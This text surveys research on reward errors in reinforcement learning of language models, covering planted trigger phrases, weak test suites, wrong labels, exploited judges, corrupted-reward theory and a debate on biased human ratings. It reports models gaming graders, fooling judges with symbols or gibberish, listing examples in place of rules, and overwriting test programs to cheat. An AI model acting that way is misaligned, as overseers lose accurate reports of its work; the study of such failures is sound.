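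To see how this quantity relates to the outcome, they trained OLMo3-7B separately with about 60 different graders. Each grader accepted any response containing a particular three-token phrase, chosen from those that the untrained model used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase rewarded | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
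|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct work. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With one of these, "reason step by", the model eventually repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and the model learned arithmetic almost as well as it did with an error-free grader.

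The disappearance is surprising, because the grader still rewarded every response that contained the phrase. Egashira and colleagues attribute it to the lack of support from the true reward. A more specific explanation, based on the growth model, is that right answers may simply have outgrown responses with the phrase. Right answers earned the same reward and were more common at the start, at about one response in six, and under softmax training the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours grows faster.

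The table is weak evidence for any safe frequency, because each phrase had only one run and 5.9% is not far from 12.8%. The "python" grader also caused collapse in OLMo, even though its initial false-positive rate was very low. Single words gave a less consistent pattern than phrases, so the outcome for Grader B, whose trigger starts at 1%, is hard to predict from these two numbers.

A grader with a lower error rate can also lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted answers on both sides of the right number and removed half of the accepted range, leaving only answers above it or only answers below it. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower final accuracy, especially in OLMo. They suggest that it pushed the model towards overestimating or underestimating. A policy that can't yet compute a sum exactly has the best chance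 of acceptance if it aims for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only when the range extends to both sides.

The experiments with unreliable triggers agree well with the growth model. When the grader accepted responses containing "python" only 50% of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was close to ideal. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about step 100. An honest attempt has to succeed more than 80% of the time to beat such a trigger, and both models could reach that success rate with an error-free grader.

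The effect of a reward error can depend on the policy. The "python" grader did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but most of the tolerances for near misses made that model collapse, while they had only made the base models plateau. This is probably because the model could already produce nearly right answers, so it earned little extra reward for improving.

The main results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from deliberately simple errors.

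### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

An error can also be harmless because it doesn't change which outputs gain probability. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises.

An output generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average. If the average is 0 and the grader gives −0.5 to a response that deserves −1, the response still loses probability, so the error is benign. Errors on very rare outputs are also benign, as explained above. A high reward for a bad response can do harm, and so can a middling reward if the bad response starts out more common than the best one.

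The same mechanism explains why some errors are beneficial. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. If the policy gives the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, the mediocre response's score initially rises about 89 times as fast. The policy concentrates on it, and the average reward approaches 0.8. The best response then has an advantage of only 0.2 and an even smaller probability, so further progress is very slow. A grader that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough.

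They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting requirements. One grader gave half a point for each requirement that a response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. When it initially met them about equally often, it tended to learn both with either grader. In some cases with unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both requirements under partial credit and failed under the stricter grader.

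The theory explains outcomes better than it predicts them. Shang and colleagues used it to adjust the usual accuracy measure for reward models, so that a wrong ranking no longer counted when the worse response still scored below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure was usually a better guide to which reward model would work best, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Some gap between theory and experiment is unsurprising, because the proofs cover only a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients.

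### Errors confined to single problems

The strongest evidence that false positives are not generally a cause for alarm comes from Zhang, who tested errors that occur in a widely used test suite. He registered his main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. He then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises, using either the original tests or the larger set of extra tests as the grader and keeping everything else the same. He trained with each grader for 400 steps on each of five seeds.

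The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out exercises, scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind the other model, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs was flat over those 400 steps and did not grow when training continued to 800. It also did not grow in two other model families.

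Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. In 9 of the 11 cases he compared, untrained models whose outputs were filtered through the same weak tests produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models. In the largest group of persistent false positives, all 55 programs he confirmed as wrong were different, so the model wasn't repeating a single trick.

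The growth model explains much of this. A right program and a wrong program that both pass the tests earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. A group reinforces only wrong programs if all its accepted programs are wrong, which was true of 11.9% of the groups with any accepted program. The wrong programs were also specific to their exercises. A program that passes weak tests for one exercise usually fails the tests for another, whereas "python" worked everywhere.

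The held-out result is only partly reassuring. The models gained only about 2 or 3 points in total on the held-out exercises, so Zhang's upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, would still be around a third of the gain. On the 47 held-out exercises with leaky tests, the model trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher. But Zhang ran that comparison after seeing the data, five exercises account for most of the difference, and the result did not replicate cleanly in the other model families.

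Wrong reference answers are also specific to single problems, yet they appear to do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with the dataset from *Spurious Rewards*, where training on supposedly incorrect answers had seemed to do little harm. They found that at least 16% of those answers were correct and removed them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems, whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes.

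Accuracy was then 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The average loss across benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The model's average training reward was 149% higher when the grader rewarded wrong answers than when it rewarded correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". With several attempts per problem, the trained model also solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than the untrained one, which suggests that it had stopped producing alternatives that sometimes worked.

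Human labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions that models must translate into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

Gupta and Joshi discuss both Zhang's weak tests and these wrong labels as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That description fits the wrong labels poorly, because the policy earned more reward by repeating its mistakes. But it couldn't use the wrong answer to one problem to earn reward on others, which may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

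Another difference between the two studies helps explain their results. A weak test suite usually still accepts the right program, but a wrong reference answer makes the grader reject every right response and accept one particular wrong one. On that problem, the false-negative rate is therefore 100%, and $J$ is negative whenever the policy gives the stored answer. Averaged over a dataset with 10% of labels wrong, $J$ remains clearly positive, even though training favours the mistake on every affected problem.

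### Graders that policies exploited in training

Researchers planted the errors in the arithmetic experiments, but Huang and colleagues observed exploitation of a grader they had built to be more accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using a rule-based checker and a small judge that re-graded any answer the checker rejected. Periodically, they had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 problems to check the training reward.

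With the checker alone, average accuracy on six benchmarks peaked at 55.0%. Adding an off-the-shelf judge raised the peak to 57.3%. Fine-tuning that judge raised its recall on difficult cases from 0.49 to 0.62, but when the policy was trained with the fine-tuned version, the reward surged after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with the checker alone.

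When Huang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned judge directly, meaningless symbols fooled it 29.5% of the time. Under the growth model, this trick should lose out to genuine attempts if the policy answers more than 30% of problems correctly. But the comparison applies to each problem separately. On a problem that the policy solves once in twenty attempts, a symbol that works 30% of the time gets six times as much reward on average, and the policy can then carry the trick over to other problems. It can also learn to use the symbols that fool the judge most often.

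The same tricks fooled the off-the-shelf judge nearly as often, 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a stronger policy wouldn't exploit the same judge. They also trained with a judge that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The tricks fooled this judge at most about 1% of the time, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

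Graders that follow exact rules can also be exploited. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state the logical rule behind them. The grader checked only whether the model's output gave the right labels, so a model could pass by listing the positive examples instead of finding a rule such as "every item with a red part is positive".

The paper found this shortcut in models trained with automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in models without such training, such as GPT-4o. It became more common on harder tasks and when models used more computation to answer. Comparing these models can't isolate the cause because they differ in many ways, but a controlled experiment supports the link to training. In that experiment, training with the label-checking grader produced the shortcut, and training with a grader that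 also required the output to work on a renamed version of the same task eliminated it.

Gupta and Joshi also report that one model in this work used the shortcut on up to 74% of hard tasks. In the controlled training, the proxy reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. By step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the true reward had stalled.

They also collect results from other graders that policies exploited.

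| Grader | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Judge that accepted stock openings | 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Judge that only accepted or rejected | 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses |
| Model for scoring reasoning steps, used to reward whole answers | Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |
| Test program that the policy could overwrite | 99.9% of responses cheated and 1.2% solved the problem |

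In the second row, half the runs collapsed, although all used the same policy and judge. This pattern would arise if policies discovered triggers by chance. If a policy stumbles on a working trigger an average of 0.69 times per run, it will find none in half of all runs. In the runs that collapsed, the policy had settled on its trigger within about 170 steps.

What the policy learned before reinforcement learning also affects whether it finds an error. In one study in the survey, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers separately fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, of which only 1.2% contained such tampering. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all despite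 seeing the same examples.

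## Whether generating its own training data makes the difference

In the collapses described so far, the policy wrote the responses it trained on, so an undeserved reward could produce more of the behaviour that earned it. This feedback could have caused the damage, but so could maximising the grader's score, which is also possible with a fixed dataset, or without any training by picking the highest-scoring of many responses.

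### How an error's share of the data grows

Suppose a developer trains the arithmetic policy to imitate the responses that the grader accepts. To isolate the effect of the error, suppose also that training can change how often the policy writes the stock phrase, but not the 30% success rate of its honest attempts.

Out of 1,000 responses, Grader B accepts 10 with the phrase and 297 others, so the phrase makes up 3.3% of the training set. If the developer never collects more data, it stays at 3.3% through any number of passes. If the developer instead samples from the updated policy and filters again, each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1/0.3, because B accepts every response with the phrase and only 30% of the rest. (This is the growth model from the previous section in discrete steps.)

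| Round | Phrase's share, Grader B, fixed dataset | Phrase's share, Grader B, fresh data | Phrase's share, Grader A, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 55% | 0.008% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 81% | 0.002% |

Grader A accepts 10% of the responses with the phrase and 34% of honest attempts, so the policy stops using the phrase. A wrong answer that A accepts by luck has the same 10% chance of being accepted next time as any other wrong answer, so the policy gains nothing by repeating it.

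In this model, responses that trigger a grader error take up a larger share of the data each round if the grader accepts them at a higher rate than the policy's other responses. Otherwise their share stays level or shrinks, even though the policy generates its own data.

In tasks with many steps, the policy's actions also affect which situations it encounters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. Suppose one location in 100 gives an undeserved reward and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that visits all locations equally often is there for about 10 steps. A policy that reaches the location in 20 steps and stays is there for 980, so the share of steps with a wrong reward rises from 1% to 98% with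 no change in the grader.

This part of the argument is weak when the policy gives a single answer to each prompt. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of learning from human feedback that many methods treat prompts as independent and each response as one action. In these methods, the developer chooses the prompts, so the policy can't steer towards ones where the grader makes mistakes. Steering matters in games and in long tasks where each action affects what comes next.

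*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) defines misalignment as the difference between the agent's goal and the designer's, averaged over what the agent does. By this measure, without its rescaling, Grader B is off by 0.01 on average for the untrained policy and by 1 for a policy that always writes the phrase. Grader A is off by 0.1 for both.

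### Two corrupted rewards in a hundred

Everitt and Krakovna's boat race is one case of a general model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. Any difference is the same on every visit, so the errors are fixed. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than it would under a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment.

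If nothing limits the corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. Every environment has a counterpart in which the true reward is $1-r$ instead of $r$, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

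Three assumptions make the problem much easier. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, only a few states are corrupt, and high rewards are common (at most half the states are worth less than 0.5, at most a tenth less than 0.1, and so on). Even under these assumptions, two corrupt states are enough to cause nearly the maximum regret. In an environment with 100 risky states, the agent can end up earning 0.01 per step when 1 was available.

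This happens because the agent, after exploring, settles on the state that looks best. In one environment consistent with its observations, that state's true reward is only 0.01, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting it, so it never gets evidence that contradicts the false reading. An idealised Bayesian agent, which treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, can fail just as badly because it gets the same evidence in both environments.

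The theorem shows that such environments exist, not how common they are. Two states corrupted at random would seldom be the best and the worst. But errors that inflate a reward can matter without that coincidence, because a maximising agent seeks out whatever scores highest.

The regret of 0.99 comes from choosing the state with the highest observed reward, not from the agent generating its own data. The agent visits every state before it settles, so a learner given the complete list of observed rewards as a fixed dataset would make the same choice. A model that only reproduced the list would be wrong about two states in 100, an average error of at most 0.02.

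An agent that chooses less greedily confirms this. *Quantilisation* means picking at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the top one. If $q$ of $N$ states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, Everitt and colleagues show that with a suitable threshold the regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

For 2 corrupt states in 100, this is 0.26. The observations and errors are the same as before, and only the rule for choosing has changed.

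Fresh zero-mean noise would average out over repeated visits, whereas a corrupt state gives the same false reading every time.

### Regret under noise and under a wrong model

Random and systematic reward errors also have different effects in bandit problems. Suppose one action has an average true reward of 0.7 and another 0.6, but the grader adds 0.2 to every reward from the second. A learner that maximizes the graded reward settles on the worse action and keeps losing an average of 0.1 per round. If the grader's errors were random and averaged to zero, a sensible learner would identify the better action after enough trials, and its average loss per round would shrink towards zero.

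Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, put both effects into one formula. Each of $k$ actions has $d$ known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features plus a deviation of at most $\varepsilon$, which the learner's linear model can't represent. Every observed reward also includes fresh zero-mean noise. After $n$ rounds, the total regret of their algorithm is at most

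$$C\left[\sqrt{d\,n\,\log(nk)} + \varepsilon\, n\,\sqrt{d}\,\log n\right]$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand term is the cost of noise. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so its average per round goes to zero. The other term is the cost of the wrong model, which grows at least in proportion to $n$. With 100 features and a deviation of 0.01, and without the constant and the logarithms, the two costs per round are as follows.

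| Rounds | Cost of noise per round | Cost of the wrong model per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Lattimore and colleagues report that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors when there are about as many actions as rounds. The observed rewards in this problem are right on average, but the learner's linear model is wrong. So with far more rounds than actions, the learner could drop the model and try every action many times, which would remove the loss. This doesn't work when the grader is wrong, because trying an action again only produces another wrong score.

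Their analysis also covers errors in the observed reward, for a simpler problem in which the learner estimates every action's value from a small sample of actions. If each observed reward is off by at most $\beta$ and the linear model is otherwise exact, the estimates are off by at most $\beta\sqrt{2d}$. With $d = 100$ features, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.14.

Supervised learning avoids this magnification. When the examples come from a fixed distribution and the learner's score is its average squared error on that distribution, the score falls to about $\varepsilon^2$ as data accumulates, with no factor of $d$. A deviation of 0.01 then causes an error of about 0.01 in a typical prediction, and more data doesn't remove it.

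The error is magnified because the learner must find one good action, not because it generates its own data. In the small-sample problem, the learner chooses which actions to test from their features alone, before it sees any reward. With 100 features, it needs to test about 630 actions, however many exist. A developer could therefore have collected the results in advance as a fixed dataset, and the guarantee would still contain the factor $\sqrt{d}$. Choosing tests in response to earlier results doesn't remove this factor either, because for some sets of features, any learner needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with $d$ to get an error close to $\varepsilon$.

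Lattimore and colleagues also show that in tasks with many steps, the loss from a wrong model can grow by a further factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is 10,000. They prove only the upper bound, but believe the factor can't be improved. Their learner uses a simulator that can start from any situation, so the loss can compound even without a policy that steers itself towards errors.

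### Exploiting errors in a fixed dataset

A developer could also store the 1,000 graded responses from the untrained arithmetic policy and look for the behaviour with the highest average reward. Under Grader B, the ten responses with the phrase average 1.0 and the 990 honest attempts average 0.3. A learner that maximises reward on this dataset will always write the phrase, even though the policy generated no further responses. The fixed dataset in the earlier table seemed safe because the learner imitated accepted responses in proportion to their number instead of maximising reward.

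Storing the data also makes chance errors permanent, as fitting a reward model does. Grader A has about a 1.3% chance of accepting at least four of the ten phrase responses, which would make the phrase appear to beat honest attempts. Fresh grading would soon correct that error, so generating new data protects the policy from random errors but also lets exploitable errors spread.

Real training methods also overoptimise on fixed data, as the direct alignment methods that Rafailov and colleagues studied did with stored preferences.

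A reward model can also be wrong about responses that are rare or absent in the stored data. Lukas, summarising joint work with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others for the 2025 ICML conference, uses the term *error–regret mismatch* for cases where the reward model is accurate on its training data but the best policy according to that model is bad. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model whose average error is below 1%. If harmful answers in some unusual style make up 0.1% of the data, a model can be completely wrong about them and still be accepted. The policy that maximises its score then gives harmful answers in that style.

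The mismatch is possible whenever the responses a bad policy would produce make up a smaller total share of the training data than the allowed error. If 100 bad policies have no responses in common, at least one policy's share must be at or below the 1% limit, whatever data the developer collects. A penalty for departing from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem, though the bad behaviour then has to be even rarer. None of this depends on how the developer finds the best policy, so the mismatch can occur without on-policy sampling. The analysis is again a worst case, and Lukas leaves open how often ordinary training produces a reward model like this.

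Distance from the data turns out to matter more than who wrote it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the behaviour of a reference policy. If a new policy raises the proxy reward by $g$, its gain in true reward is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

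Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.46 when $\chi^2$ is 2. When $\chi^2$ is 10, the lower bound falls to −0.41, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The formula doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't measure how the proxy and true rewards are related there.

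Liu, Sun and Zheng use this reasoning to train policies against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Similar pessimism can protect a learner that has only stored data. If the learner assigns a low value to everything the data doesn't cover, it can't exploit errors there. If the stored responses are also mostly good, staying close to them may produce a good policy even when the rewards are poor. But pessimism about unfamiliar responses wouldn't help against Grader B, because the ten undeserved rewards are in the data.

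### Selection with no training at all

Best-of-n selection separates the effect of maximising from the effect of feedback more cleanly, because the policy never changes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without seeing the unit tests. When one program per problem was picked at random, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. The selected programs passed the hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for random ones.

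The judge accepted about 45% of wrong programs, which helps explain the result. When the model can't solve a problem, generating 16 wrong programs creates many chances for the judge to accept one. Selecting an accepted program then improves the judge's verdict, but the program is still wrong.

Zhou found similar inflation in training. Qwen3-4B answered school word problems from GSM8K in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers, and training favoured those it accepted over those it rejected. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

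These two experiments differ in task, model and starting gap, so they can't show whether training or selection does more damage. They do show that a faulty judge can produce large false gains without any feedback. Zhang cites Zhou's result to support his own conclusion that training mostly selects errors the model already makes.

In the training experiment, most of the inflation seems to have come from the first update, which used examples written by the untrained model. Over five rounds with new responses each time, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed. Fresh data may have helped maintain the inflation, but there is little sign that the inflation depended on it.

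### What fresh data adds

When a model generates its own training data, the effects of selection can compound over rounds. Best-of-16 selection with Grader B filters only once. If every problem is equally hard, about 3% of the selected answers contain the phrase and 96% are right, so selecting with this grader is very useful. After five rounds of training with the same grader, the phrase appears in 81% of responses if honest attempts don't improve, as the earlier table shows.

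The difference is largest for rare triggers. On a problem that the policy never solves, best-of-n needs 69 responses for a 50% chance of including a trigger that appears in 1% of responses, and about 693,000 for a trigger that appears in one in a million. On-policy training needs to sample the trigger only often enough to reinforce it, after which the policy produces it more often in later rounds. Small changes over many rounds can also lead the policy to responses that the original model would practically never have written.

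Zhou's results weakly support this. The original judge, which was itself unchanged, accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The number of wrong answers stayed almost the same, so training had changed which ones the model gave. Judges from three model families newly accepted 255 wrong answers, including 117 that none of the three had accepted before training. Still, training may only have made the model repeat mistakes it already made occasionally, as Zhang's comparison with untrained models suggests for his test suites.

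Training a model on data it generates doesn't cause the inflation when the reward is correct. Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and questions but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. The gap between verdicts and truth changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways to train on correct responses, and the on-policy version performed better.

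A direct test would keep a faulty grader fixed and vary only the source of the responses. One group of models would train repeatedly on stored responses from the initial policy, and the other would train on fresh responses they generate themselves, with the same number of updates and the same objective. None of the experiments above does this. Zhang changed the grader but not the source of the data, and Zhou changed several things at once. It is therefore still unknown how much of the damage in real training comes from models generating their own training data.

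On-policy training also has two advantages over learning from stored data. First, the policy earns nothing from a grading error it never reaches, as with the instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python". Second, a learner that extrapolates from a fixed dataset may assign high value to ungraded responses, whereas an on-policy learner can try such a response and use the grader's score to correct its estimate. If the grader itself is wrong, however, its score confirms the mistake.

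The other advantage is that a growing error becomes easier to see. Someone who reads 20 random responses has an 18% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them, and is almost certain to see one that occurs in half. But the reader has to recognise it as an error. Gibberish and empty answers are obvious, whereas the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment looked well structured and were on average shorter than before. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer, while comparison with the correct answers exposed every one.

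### What "categorically more dangerous" can mean

People who call exploitable errors categorically more dangerous than random ones may mean that more data eventually removes the harm from random errors but not from exploitable ones. The theory supports this under some conditions. If $J$ is positive, random errors average out, apart from the effects of a KL penalty and a limited budget. A learner that relies on a grader with fixed errors can lose the same amount every round indefinitely.

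The difference between random and consistent errors already exists in supervised learning, where consistent mislabelling also remains a problem however much data is added. Reinforcement learning can make the permanent loss much larger. With two wrong entries in 100, a predictor loses at most 0.02 on average, but an agent that maximises its score can lose 0.99. The larger loss comes from pursuing the highest score, so it can occur even when the learner doesn't generate its own data.

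They may instead mean that exploitable errors spread differently. An error's share is constant in a fixed dataset but can multiply from round to round in on-policy training. That is a difference in kind, but it arises only when the trigger earns more reward than the policy's alternatives. Zhang saw no growth in the share of rewarded false positives over 400 steps. The growth is also limited, since a policy can collect undeserved rewards only for answers it gets wrong. As Zhou points out, the judge's acceptance rate can't exceed true accuracy by more than one minus that accuracy. When he let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap reached only 9 points.

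Exploitable errors do not always do more harm than random ones. Zhou trained a Gemma model five times with the same faulty judge, and two of the runs showed no inflation. OLMo ended up more accurate with a grader that rewarded the phrase "let me verify" than with one that rejected half of all correct answers at random. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, purely random errors wiped out nearly all of the model's ability once $J$ fell below zero.

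## Whether tolerance of label noise extends to biased human ratings

Human raters make systematic errors as well as random ones. For example, they tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, even when flawed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) similarly distinguishes mislabelling from a mismatch between the true reward and the one the person has in mind. As in supervised learning, more labels reduce the effect of random mislabelling but not of the mismatch.

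Random mistakes can still do harm once a reward model has learned them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing the highest-scoring of many responses backfired more when the reward model had learned from noisy labels or from fewer labels. The harder dispute is over whether training a very capable AI on ratings that are wrong in the same way every time would slightly reduce its performance or end in disaster.

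### Yudkowsky's claim and Davis's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made the pessimistic case in item 20 of his 2022 "List of Lethalities". *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, quotes the item in full. Yudkowsky claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that predicts ratings well will learn these errors too, because doing so improves its predictions. A system that perfectly maximised those ratings would seek out whatever people overrate, which he concludes would kill them.

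A comment on the dialogue gives an everyday example of such an error. If someone asks how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say there is no limit. An AI that took this answer literally would spend everything on one child.

In a series of fictional debates by Zack M. Davis, the optimist, Simplicia, asks why we should expect biased ratings to make a future AI lethal, and not just slightly worse, when image classifiers tolerate random labels.

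The classifiers coped only while the correct label was still the most common. Wentworth and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagreed about a version of the image experiment in which the wrong labels favoured particular classes. Accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% as the leading wrong label became as common as the correct one. Wentworth took this as support for Yudkowsky, since the classifier would presumably learn the wrong label once raters chose it most often. Turner replied that a bias towards one wrong class is already an error that can be described compactly, yet it did little damage while the wrong label was in the minority.

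Both observations fit a classifier that outputs the label it assigns the highest probability. (Accuracy began to fall somewhat before the tie, so this can't be the whole explanation.) For human ratings, then, the average error rate matters less than whether raters misjudge some kinds of response more than half the time.

Wentworth found a closer test in an OpenAI experiment that trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. By his rough reading of the charts for language tasks, the weak model was right on 60% of questions, and the strong model disagreed with it on 10% of those, which adds 6 percentage points to the strong model's error rate. On the other 40%, the strong model repeated the weak model's mistake about 70% of the time, which adds 28 points. He concluded that most of the strong model's errors came from learning the weak model's errors.

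That conclusion probably overstates the effect. Some questions are hard for both models, so the strong model would have got some of them wrong even with perfect labels. If it would have made half of the repeated mistakes anyway, copying would account for 14 points instead of 28. Turner also pointed out that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The experiment shows that models can learn a supervisor's errors, but not that greater capability makes them learn more of those errors.

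### Small errors everywhere, or large errors somewhere

Tyre asked Wentworth why a reward model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that it wouldn't be if it were only a little off everywhere. He objected to the word "bias" because it suggests the data is roughly right, whereas he thinks that in many kinds of situations, human ratings are far from what people want.

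A short calculation shows why "everywhere" matters. Suppose the proxy reward $r$ is never more than $C$ away from the true reward $r^*$. If $\hat{y}$ is the response with the highest proxy reward and $y^*$ is the best response, then

$$r^*(\hat{y}) \ge r(\hat{y}) - C \ge r(y^*) - C \ge r^*(y^*) - 2C$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, if the proxy's error never exceeds $C = 0.01$, maximising the proxy loses at most 0.02. An average error of 0.01 gives no such guarantee, as the error–regret mismatch shows. Simplicia is therefore right to predict a small loss when errors are small everywhere, or when the mix of cases stays fixed. That prediction can be wrong when a system searches for the highest score.

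The requirement is less strict than it sounds. Wentworth notes that large errors in rating bad outcomes can be harmless if the proxy still gives those outcomes low scores. Tyre adds that some situations are too unlikely for their ratings to matter much, though he accepts that a very capable AI might create situations nobody had foreseen.

Tyre also offered an apparent counterexample from his own life, but it fits Wentworth's condition. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he ended up reading lighter, faster books. He saw this as a failure of approximation because light books are not exotic. But page counts may have tracked what he valued only while his choice of books stayed the same. They greatly overstated the value of light books, and the new target led him to choose those.

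Commenters disagreed about how general the problem is. One pointed out that if the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, very strong selection on the proxy can still produce unlimited true value, as long as extreme values are more common than extreme errors. Another replied that a badly specified proxy may not contain the true value as a component, so the two can agree on familiar cases and be almost unrelated elsewhere. The first commenter defended the model but conceded that independence was its weakest assumption. Errors caused by raters' habits are unlikely to be independent of the response being rated.

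People's ratings can be far off. Wentworth gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memories. If time on rides is worth 1 and time in queues 0, the day was worth 0.05 on average as he lived it and 0.70 as he remembers it. A developer who trained on ratings of remembered days would get an error of 0.65, which is much more than a slight bias. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the designer cares about the experience or the memory, and people may not have settled that.

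Tyre thought this vagueness might help. Giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations might rule out every harmful interpretation, even if the remaining concept was fuzzy. Wentworth accepted that an AI that pursued such a concept might turn out all right, but he doubted that training on ratings would produce one.

### Predicting the rater or thinking as the rater does

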